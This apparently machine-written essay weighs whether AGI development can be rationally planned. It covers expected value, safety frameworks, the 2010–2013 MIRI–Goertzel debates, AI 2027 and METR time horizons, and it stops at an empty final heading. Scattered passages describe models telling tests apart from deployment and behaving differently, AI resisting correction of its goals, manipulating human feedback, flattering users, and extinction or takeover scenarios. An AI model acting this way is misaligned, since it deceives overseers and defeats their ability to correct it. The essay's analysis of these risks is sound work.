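# Can rational planning manage the development of artificial general intelligence safely?

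## What it would mean to plan the development of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The people who run both companies say such systems could cure diseases and speed up science but could also do catastrophic damage. Since at least 2010, researchers have argued over whether anyone can plan such a project sensibly. Planning it would mean estimating what the technology will do, weighing its likely harms against its benefits, and deciding in advance what to do if things go wrong. Researchers disagree about planning itself as well as the technology, because planners have no earlier project like it to learn from.

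### AGI and alignment

Definitions of AGI set different thresholds. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", while *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) requires only human-level or higher intelligence across a wide range of tasks. A rule that takes effect "when AGI arrives" is useless if two engineers can look at the same system and disagree about whether it has arrived. They probably will disagree, because the abilities of real systems are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, describes systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, but its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes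 the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) somewhere further on.

Alignment, roughly, means getting an AI system to act as people intend. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it as behaviour in line with human intentions and values, and notes that no definition is universally accepted. Part of the difficulty is that "intentions" can refer to a person's literal order, the wish behind it, or the preferences revealed by their past behaviour, and the "person" may be one user or all of humanity. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a much narrower sense, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. Alignment work in that sense is just work on making the system better at its tasks. A system that excels at its tasks could still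 be misaligned in the broader sense if it pursued something its makers never wanted or undermined their control over it. Most of the dispute about AGI concerns that possibility.

### Expected value and subjective probability

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and V(o) is the value of that outcome.

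A traveller going home by train after a meeting can buy a cheap ticket for £40, valid on one train only, or a flexible ticket for £60. If the meeting overruns, the holder of the cheap ticket must buy another for £100. With a 30% chance of an overrun, the cheap ticket costs £70 on average (£40 plus 30% of £100), so the flexible ticket is the better buy. With a 10% chance, the cheap ticket costs £50 on average and is the better buy. The two tickets cost the same on average when the chance of an overrun is 20%.

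If the traveller has sat through fifty such meetings and fifteen overran, the 30% is a frequency. If this is a first meeting with a new client, it is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Such a number isn't arbitrary. Someone who believes in a 30% chance should regard 30p as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the meeting overruns. Over many such judgements, anyone can also check whether the things that person rated at 30% happened about 30% of the time. Nearly all probabilities about AGI are subjective. When a researcher puts the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity at 10% (a catastrophe probability, or "p(doom)" in the field's slang), the figure isn't based on a record of earlier cases, and nobody could check the forecast if humanity died out.

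Decisions about AGI are harder than the choice of a train ticket for two reasons. First, the best and worst outcomes are so extreme that raising the probability of disaster from 1% to 5% can reverse the decision, and nobody has the evidence to rule out such a shift. Economists encounter this problem as soon as they calculate break-even points for AGI. OpenAI calls both the upside and the downside boundless, and if that is taken literally, the expected value is undefined. Second, the probabilities depend on what people do. Our traveller cannot shorten the meeting, but an AI developer can change the probability of disaster by testing a model longer, guarding it better or declining to release it.

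### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but does know the odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this risk and distinguished it from uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the odds. In the still worse case of deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on which outcomes are possible, how likely they are, or which model links actions to outcomes.

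The future of AI looks much more like the last of these than like roulette. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats three courses up to 2030 as plausible: progress slows or flattens, perhaps because data or energy runs short; it continues at recent rates; or it accelerates dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The extreme version of the third course is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. A safeguard that takes two years to develop might be ready well before it is needed if progress stalls, but far too late if progress accelerates. Governments also face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first.

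Some analysts respond to deep uncertainty by looking for an action that does tolerably well across many different futures, or that leaves other choices open, rather than the one with the highest expected value. Defenders of expected value reply that any choice still implies a judgement about probabilities. A traveller who buys the cheap ticket without estimating whether the meeting will overrun has acted as though the chance of an overrun were below 20%. A company that starts a training run has likewise acted as though the chance of disaster were low enough, whether or not anyone there wrote down a figure. This is a fair reply, but a probability implied by a choice is no more reliable for having been pointed out.

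### Proof, promises and correction

Plans for AGI differ mainly in what their makers have to get right beforehand. The most demanding approach is to prove a design safe before building it. Engineers already do something like this for small, critical programs through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Builders who take this approach must predict how the system will behave in every situation the specification covers, though they don't need to forecast when AGI will arrive. They also need a specification that captures what people mean by "safe", which depends on the unsettled definition of alignment. Present systems suit the method badly because developers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and even specialists understand their inner workings poorly. OpenAI mentions formal verification only as a method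 that people have found impractical at scale and that future AI might make easier.

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or risk appears. A company might promise, for example, not to release a model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon unless it has stronger safeguards. To make such a promise, the company must predict which capabilities will be dangerous, but not when they will appear. It must also predict that its tests will detect them in time, that the precaution will work, and that it will still be willing to take the precaution when a competitor is a few weeks behind. Companies usually make these promises in safety frameworks, which twelve companies published or updated in 2025. Most of the commitments in them remain voluntary.

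Testing is a weak point here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from actual deployment. A dangerous capability could therefore cross the threshold unnoticed. Deciding what to measure is also hard. In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better), together with other evaluations. But perplexity is at best a gauge of general ability, so someone would still have to work out which dangers appear at which score.

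Step-by-step correction requires the least foresight. A company releases a system, watches what goes wrong, fixes it and applies the lesson to the next system. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and defends it partly by arguing that most expert predictions in the field have been wrong so far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a small example. Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

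Even this approach depends on the prediction that each step will be small enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next, and for people to repair whatever breaks. OpenAI expects continuous progress and finds that reassuring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a reply by one of its contributors, *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. The contributor points out that a process can follow a predictable trend and still move too fast for anyone to manage, and that OpenAI itself expects a world that differs from today's more than today's does from the 1500s.

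Trial and error also depends on being able to undo the error. A company can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published, so some mistakes are already permanent. An AI system that killed everyone, or escaped human control for good, would be the extreme case, because there would be no next attempt. The MIRI author says that being scientific does not require running an experiment that is likely to kill us all. OpenAI accepts part of this, since one of its reasons for releasing weaker systems early is to reduce the number of situations in which people get only one try. People still disagree about whether early failures resemble late ones. If they do, small failures may teach developers how to prevent a large one, but they give little warning if the worst behaviour appears only once a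 system is capable enough to succeed at it.

Delay also does permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Such harm is final for the people who suffer it, but everyone else can still change course.

### Manage, adapt or stop

Amodei believes that people can manage the development of AGI. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something seems wrong. In the formula above, he is claiming that P(disaster | a) varies greatly between the developer's possible actions, and that the right ones make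 it very small. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. OpenAI holds broadly the same position. For either company to be right, developers must be able to tell good choices from bad ones before they see the results, and competition must leave them room to make the good ones.

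Other people doubt that anyone can see far enough ahead for this. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that people who predict AI will end humanity are in no better position. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They favour resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb and recover from harm without having predicted its exact form. This can involve sturdier critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions with the staff and skills to respond to new threats. This approach doesn't require a long-range forecast of AI, but it does assume that the harms will be small enough for a society to absorb.

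Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, think no available plan would work and want a worldwide halt to building superintelligence. A MIRI author's reply to OpenAI gives one version of the reasoning. OpenAI has no solution to the alignment problem and hopes a powerful AI system will help find one. But nobody knows how capable a system must be to solve alignment, or how capable it must be to cause a global catastrophe, and the two levels could be the same. The author concludes that a company which admits it might cause extinction has to show that it won't, and should stop racing until it can. That need not rule out ever building superintelligence, since the author mentions other paths between "never" and "as quickly as possible". Supporters of a halt also rely on a forecast that governments could detect and prevent secret projects for as long as the halt lasted.

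Cowen and the MIRI author both start from the premise that we don't know how AGI will turn out, but they give opposite advice. Cowen argues that this uncertainty is a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. The MIRI author argues that a decent chance of extinction is reason enough to wait, even if we don't know the exact chance.

### From argument to schedule in 2026

For years the choice between these positions was mostly hypothetical. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the weak models of the time. By 2026 companies had specific training runs to hold back, and they had to decide when to slow down, for how long and on what evidence, with schedules and money at stake. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support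 international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It conceded that it is hard to predict how much this automation will speed up progress. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models that it meant to deploy. OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Leaders of both companies published essays on 30 November that asked for limits on AI development, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

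Events like these let us check a plan against what happened. We can ask what its makers had to predict and whether they predicted it correctly. We can also ask what observation would trigger a precaution, whether anyone could have made it in time, and, if the trigger came, whether the people responsible did what they had promised. A plan can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A forecast of dates may fail while the plan survives, if its trigger was a capability and not a year. A company may also take a costly precaution that no trigger required. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's delay. The delay is therefore good evidence that the company will sometimes slow down by choice, but weak evidence that it would obey a rule it had written years earlier.

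## The 2010–2013 dispute between AGI builders and the Singularity Institute

Until 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its researchers thought that someone should work out how to make AGI safe before anyone built it. Ben Goertzel, one of the institute's advisers, disagreed. He was building an AGI system called OpenCog, which the institute and his company, Novamente, had helped to fund when it started in 2008. Followers of the institute filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail, and in October 2010 he replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

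The two sides agreed on more than the tone of those comments suggests. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, held written dialogues with Goertzel and two other researchers, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) lists six statements that all three accepted, including that AGI is likely this century, that it might destroy humanity, and that a good result will take careful effort. The two sides disagreed about whether that effort could come before building AGI.

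### The Scary Idea

The "Scary Idea", as Goertzel worded it, is the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He had found no written case for it, so he pieced together a four-part argument from what the institute's people had told him. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. Second, human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into ignoring them. Third, once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it. Fourth, unless the takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, the resulting system will probably not respect people's right to exist.

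Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible but unproven. He thought human values were robust, because they had already changed many times. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but thought it very unlikely before some AGI had plainly matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no firm opinion on how a takeoff would end, because that would depend on features of AGI that researchers had yet to discover.

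He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. A proof about a real machine rests on assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. It also needs a mathematical definition of "friendly", but people know their own values mostly through feeling and practice. Goertzel had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals while it rewrote itself, but running it would take far too much computing power. He suspected that any general intelligence on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable.

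Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, and study both their ethics and their abilities. Researchers would develop a theory from these observations, and humanity would then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. This is also a plan, and it assumes that early systems will be weak enough to study safely and that people will be able to stop if the results alarm them. But Goertzel undermined the second assumption in the same post by saying that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he is right, pausing was never a real option, and his plan amounts to continuing to build AGI and learning along the way.

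### Probability for minds with limited computing power

Muehlhauser opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) with the question of how to reason, because he suspected that he and Goertzel disagreed about it. Most of their early exchanges concern what Muehlhauser called "technical rationality", meaning the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory, together with the psychology of how human brains break those laws. On this view, a person planning AGI should assign probabilities to the outcomes, revise them as evidence comes in, and choose the action with the highest expected value.

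Two classic arguments support probability as the standard. The physicist Richard Cox began by giving every statement a number for how plausible it is. He required that the numbers agree with ordinary logic and that different ways of reaching the same conclusion give the same number. He showed that such numbers, after a change of scale if necessary, must obey the rules of probability. For example, the probability that A and B are both true can be calculated as either P(A) × P(B | A) or P(B) × P(A | B). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' theorem, P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B), which is the rule for revising a belief in A after learning B.

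The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument, which is about betting. Suppose someone regards 60p as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if AGI arrives by 2050, and also for a bet that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell that person both bets for £1.20 and pay out exactly £1 whatever happens, so the person is certain to lose 20p. A bookmaker can guarantee someone a loss in this way if, and only if, that person's prices break the rules of probability.

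Goertzel accepted the mathematics but denied that it applied to real minds, because only a mind with unlimited computing power could make sure that every route to a conclusion gave the same answer. Even 100 yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The rules also require certainty about anything that logic settles, such as whether a particular 300-digit number is prime, but a sensible person can be unsure about that.

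Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate. He said science had done better than faith and tradition because it came closer to that ideal. Goertzel called this a naive history of science. He added that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is very limited, and that Muehlhauser's confidence in explicit probability was therefore an act of faith.

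The approximation reply answers part of the objection. People can use an ideal that nobody can reach to find mistakes, and the person with the two 60p prices would be better off changing one of them. But reasoning that looks more like the ideal doesn't always lead to better decisions. A perfect chess player would follow every line of play to the end of the game. No program can do this, so programmers make it stop early and estimate who is ahead, and they find out which shortcuts win by having it play games. Muehlhauser needed similar evidence that explicit probabilities help people with large, unfamiliar decisions, but he had only a disputed account of the history of science. He also defined his method so that it could hardly fail. When Goertzel suggested that training analysts to avoid bias might help them less than changing their workplace culture, Muehlhauser replied that in that case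 it would be technically rational not to train them.

Goertzel's objection doesn't support relying on intuition either. His OpenCog project included a probabilistic reasoning engine, and his intuitions led him to think that precognition and extrasensory perception probably exist.

A more serious gap for anyone planning AGI is that both arguments concern only whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the chance of survival at 99% is as safe from the bookmaker as someone who says 90% and 10%. Choosing between them would require evidence, and in 2012 neither side had an AGI to observe. At the end of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel admitted that on both sides "reason is far weaker than intuition", and that although he felt strongly that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent,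 he could only argue that it might be.

### Design or upbringing

The argument from random minds treats AGI as a random draw from possible minds, almost all of which would be deadly. Goertzel recalled hearing it in 2010 from Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, in a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University. He answered that nobody proposes to build a random mind, and that builders would choose goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise the system with care and bring it into society.

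He was right about the lottery. An aircraft engineer's chances of success don't depend on how few random heaps of metal can fly. The institute needed a reason to think that AGI designers would fail to give a system the right goal even when they tried. Muehlhauser had a better argument for this, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI with almost any final goal has reason to gather resources and to stop people changing that goal, because both make success more likely. A designer who got the goal slightly wrong would then face a capable system with reason to resist correction. Goertzel objected that Bostrom had claimed this only for "a wide range" of goals, and that in practice a system's intelligence would shape its goals. He thought a superintelligence would be unlikely to stick with a goal like calculating the digits of pi. A reader commented under the dialogue that some very intelligent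 humans happily devote themselves to calculating those digits.

Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, rejected the idea of safety by design. Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, began from different definitions of intelligence. Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. He argued that an intelligent system therefore forms new goals from its experience, and that these need not follow from the goals its designers gave it. He compared demanding a safe AI to demanding that parents have only babies who will never become criminals. He expected safety to come mainly from education, and thought researchers would learn how to educate an AGI by working with "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would protect its final goals however much its lesser goals changed. He also said that much safety work, such as finding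 out what people actually want, could begin before any AGI existed.

Wang admitted that a good education couldn't guarantee safety, since even a well-meaning system might do damage in a new situation out of ignorance. This makes his comparison with children less comforting. Parents can risk mistakes partly because children stay weaker than adults for years, but Wang gave no reason to expect the same of baby AGIs.

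Hibbard, a retired computer scientist from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested that machines could learn human values from data. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs based on those rules had worked poorly, and programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real language did better. Hibbard expected the same with values, and thought that any machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn them. Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn human values but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". A confidence trickster, for example, may understand a victim's wishes perfectly well without wanting to fulfil them. Hibbard worried more about an AI that faithfully served a few rich and powerful people.

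On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute, by then renamed MIRI, discussed its strategy with three outsiders. According to MIRI (2014), these were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. GiveWell (2010) had judged that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), an edited and partly paraphrased transcript of the discussion, contains a more careful version of the argument about upbringing.

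Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to be built in from the start, and he put more trust in statistical testing than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky said he would trust a test within its limits. If 1,000 draws from a barrel all come out well, the chance that the next draw fails is about 1 in 1,000 (1 in 1,002 by Laplace's rule of succession). That estimate holds only if the next draw comes from the same barrel, and he thought superintelligence would change the barrel. His example was an AI that makes people happy in every test because that is its only way of making them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it does that instead.

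Steinhardt and Amodei objected that such a badly confused AI would never get that far. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would know the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers would be the ones confused about which it was pursuing. He said that "reality bites back" when beliefs are wrong. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards makes bad predictions and breaks down or corrects itself, whereas one with a slightly wrong goal makes good predictions and carries on. This is a good answer to Hibbard, because extra intelligence would correct the machine's beliefs without changing its goals.

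Human feedback might still provide the correction that reality doesn't. Amodei suggested an AI that explains its proposed steps and gets feedback from people on whether those steps make sense, with limits on the process to make manipulation less likely. Yudkowsky responded to proposals of this kind with "You're doomed, it will manipulate you", because a system that learns what people approve of also learns how to fool them. Karnofsky thought researchers would solve such problems more easily once they had better AI to experiment on. Amodei concluded that the central disagreement was over how hard it would be to see inside an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that if safe AI proved much easier than he expected, the reason would be that AIs were easier to see inside.

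### "Non-zero risk" and the burden of proof

Goertzel also accused the institute's supporters of changing their claim under pressure. By his account, they would say that an AGI without a proof of safety was almost sure to destroy humanity, but when he asked why, they would speak only of a "non-zero risk" and say that it was better to be safe than sorry. The evidence is his recollection of several conversations. Muehlhauser didn't contest it, and he conceded in March 2012 that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. The strong claim did appear in the institute's written work, though. Goertzel complained that a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon had avoided it, but Hibbard quoted the same paper as saying that "the default outcome from advanced AI is human extinction".

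An expected-value calculation shows when the retreat matters. Suppose, on an invented scale, that safe AGI is worth 100, extinction is worth −1,000 and never building AGI is worth 0. If p is the probability of extinction, building is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. This is positive only when p is below about 9%. Someone who retreats from 90% to 20% has given up the claim that extinction is nearly certain but still has a good case against building. That case fails if they retreat to 1%, because building is then worth 89. Both 20% and 1% are non-zero, so showing that the risk is non-zero can't settle the decision unless the stakes are so vast that even a minute probability outweighs everything else. Not building AGI also has risks, since Goertzel thought it might protect people from other dangerous technologies.

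Muehlhauser wanted safety research to come first, so the more useful comparison is between building now and building later. Suppose ten years of safety research would lower the probability of extinction from p to q, and that the deaths and misery AGI could have prevented during the wait count as a loss of 10 on the same scale. Waiting is better if 1,100(p − q) is greater than 10, so the research must cut the risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points, whether the risk starts at 5% or 90%. Goertzel and Wang had a serious reply, because they believed that theory without working systems would achieve very little. The institute could give up "almost sure" and still argue for delay, but it had to show that its research would work.

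In his closing remarks to Muehlhauser, Goertzel pointed out that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, but banning someone else's project takes an ironclad argument or a lot of public hysteria. This was a fair description of politics. Hibbard also thought it would be impossible to slow AI down, because businesses, investors, politicians and armies all wanted it.

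It is much weaker as a rule for deciding who should have to prove what. It suits projects whose failures fall mainly on the people who chose them, and AGI could kill people who had no say. If each of ten teams may act on its own intuition and nine judge the project too dangerous, the tenth can still go ahead and put everyone at risk. Regulators make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, partly because patients can't check for themselves. Muehlhauser put a similar case to Wang, who had argued that more safety requires more research on all related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether that included research to make bird flu deadlier to humans. Wang didn't address the virus, but said that nobody had the evidence to ask AGI researchers to slow down.

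Goertzel was right that caution can also harm people. He wrote that avoiding beneficial AGI over speculative fears would be "killing my grandma". A rule against anything that could conceivably lead to catastrophe would stop a great deal of useful work. But he presented the choice as one between proof and hysteria, and left out the possibility that developers might hold back their own work. Muehlhauser hoped to persuade a few leading researchers to do that, and gave the example of Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. In 2026 Amodei, who had argued against the institute's approach in 2013, held back a training run at Anthropic although there was no proof of danger and no ban.

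### What trained systems changed

Today's leading AI models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, and neither side was building such a system. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky says that neural networks "lost", and Steinhardt corrects him, calling them "the hottest thing around". OpenCog, a hand-designed combination of separate components, was about half built in 2012 and did not lead to today's models. Muehlhauser made the better forecast when he told the 2013 meeting that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs.

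This left the institute's programme with little to work on. Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose goals a programmer could read and whose self-modifications provably preserved those goals, but a trained network has no separate part where its goals are written down. This made the danger he saw in opaque systems more pressing and his remedy harder to apply. By its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute was turning from foundational research to policy and to cooperation on halting AI progress.

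Other predictions from the institute fared badly. Muehlhauser had expected a superintelligence to recognise only precise instructions, and he had said that reinforcement learners could not take on human-friendly goals. Current models are not superintelligent, but they handle vague requests well, and developers use reinforcement learning to make them more helpful. Yudkowsky expected commercial AI to stay "well below human levels of abstraction" until a sudden jump, but commercial systems improved visibly over several years, reaching Olympiad-level mathematics in 2025. So far this looks more like Goertzel's gradual path, though it is weak evidence about what will happen once AI systems do most AI research, which is when Yudkowsky expected the jump.

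Hibbard's comparison with language turned out to be apt, since statistical learning from text produced systems with extensive knowledge of what people value. This doesn't settle his argument with Muehlhauser, who had accepted that an AI would have this knowledge but doubted that it would be motivated to act on it.

Wang and Goertzel expected people to learn about safety from real systems, and companies now do much of their safety work that way. But training differs from a child's upbringing, because a model absorbs most of its text before anyone talks to it, and a company can then put copies in front of millions of people. Nobody has yet developed the theory of AGI ethics that Goertzel hoped for, and competing companies, not humanity collectively, have chosen most of the next steps.

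Amodei later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. The method made models much more useful, but it also rewards whatever pleases the people giving the feedback, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint. In April 2025 OpenAI noticed that an update to ChatGPT flattered users and withdrew it within days, much as Karnofsky and Amodei would have hoped. Yudkowsky's worry about the barrel is harder to dismiss. A model that distinguishes tests from real use, as models now more often do, may pass 1,000 tests and behave differently afterwards.

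## AI 2027, a dated forecast checked against events

On 3 April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario full of predictions that readers could check month by month. Ben Goertzel and the Singularity Institute had made no such predictions in their arguments. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American AI company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a former OpenAI researcher. He and his colleagues noted that a scenario he wrote more than a year before ChatGPT had correctly foreseen American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

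In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain concentrates on models that can help with AI research, and automates much of its coding in early 2026. That summer China combines its AI projects to catch up. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, and that year its systems take over the research and produce superintelligence. In one ending, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. AI 2027 gives numbers for much of this, including test scores, computing power and revenue, so its authors could later measure how far reality had fallen behind the story.

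### Where the dates came from

The year 2027 came from one forecaster's judgement. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, meaning the date by which Kokotajlo saw an even chance that AGI would have arrived. Lifland accepted that every added detail made the story less likely to come true, but he thought a specific hypothesis was still worthwhile. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030. *AI 2027* therefore describes faster progress than its authors expected, and its title is easy to mistake for a prediction.

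They also built a timelines model, whose median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028. The model extended a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had published that trend two weeks before the scenario came out. The scenario was nearly finished by then, so its dates weren't based on METR's trend, though the trend became the main evidence for and against them.

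### Measuring AI in human working time

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people as they do them. The original set ran from jobs of a few seconds, such as spotting a suspicious file, to an eight-hour job of speeding up code for graphics chips, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). AI models then attempt the same tasks. They succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results to find its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

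Measuring tasks by how long they take people let researchers compare very different AI systems on a single scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that older tests couldn't do this because models soon mastered each one, and scores on it couldn't be compared with scores on its replacement. On METR's scale, GPT-2, from 2019, failed every task that took a person more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and faster in 2024.

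In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that had gone into the tasks but rejected human time as the measure of their difficulty. A job may take a person a day because it needs hard thinking or because it needs a lot of typing, and the typing is much easier for a machine. Later results support part of this objection. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks; its author had expected about four times. On a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked software tasks and four to six hours on the companies' internal tasks.

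A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, and it has few very long tasks, so a handful of results can move the estimate by hours. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too little data. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, as *METR Time Horizons* describes. The next month it estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14 hours, and a commenter on *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* called the result noise because the model didn't seem much better than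 Opus 4.5. METR could add longer tasks again, but it would have to find skilled people willing to spend weeks on each one.

METR's first paper projected that the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of human work, between late 2028 and early 2031. Newer figures give earlier dates. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's later estimate, so reaching 167 hours would take about 3.8 more doublings. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The horizon would reach 167 hours in January 2027 at the faster rate and in February 2028 at the slower one. METR revised its estimates in March 2026, after it published the doubling times but before it published the 12-hour figure, so the two don't rest on quite the same data. But starting from 14 hours would bring the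 dates forward by only three to six weeks. Nearly all of the 13-month gap between the two dates comes from the choice of which years to include in the trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* favours the recent, faster rate. It reports that three of four measures of capability sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, and that two straight lines with a break between them fit the data best. *METR Time Horizons* includes an argument for the slower rate, which is that the fast gains came while companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and that they can't keep doing so once it takes a large share of their budgets.

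### A curve with a built-in end date

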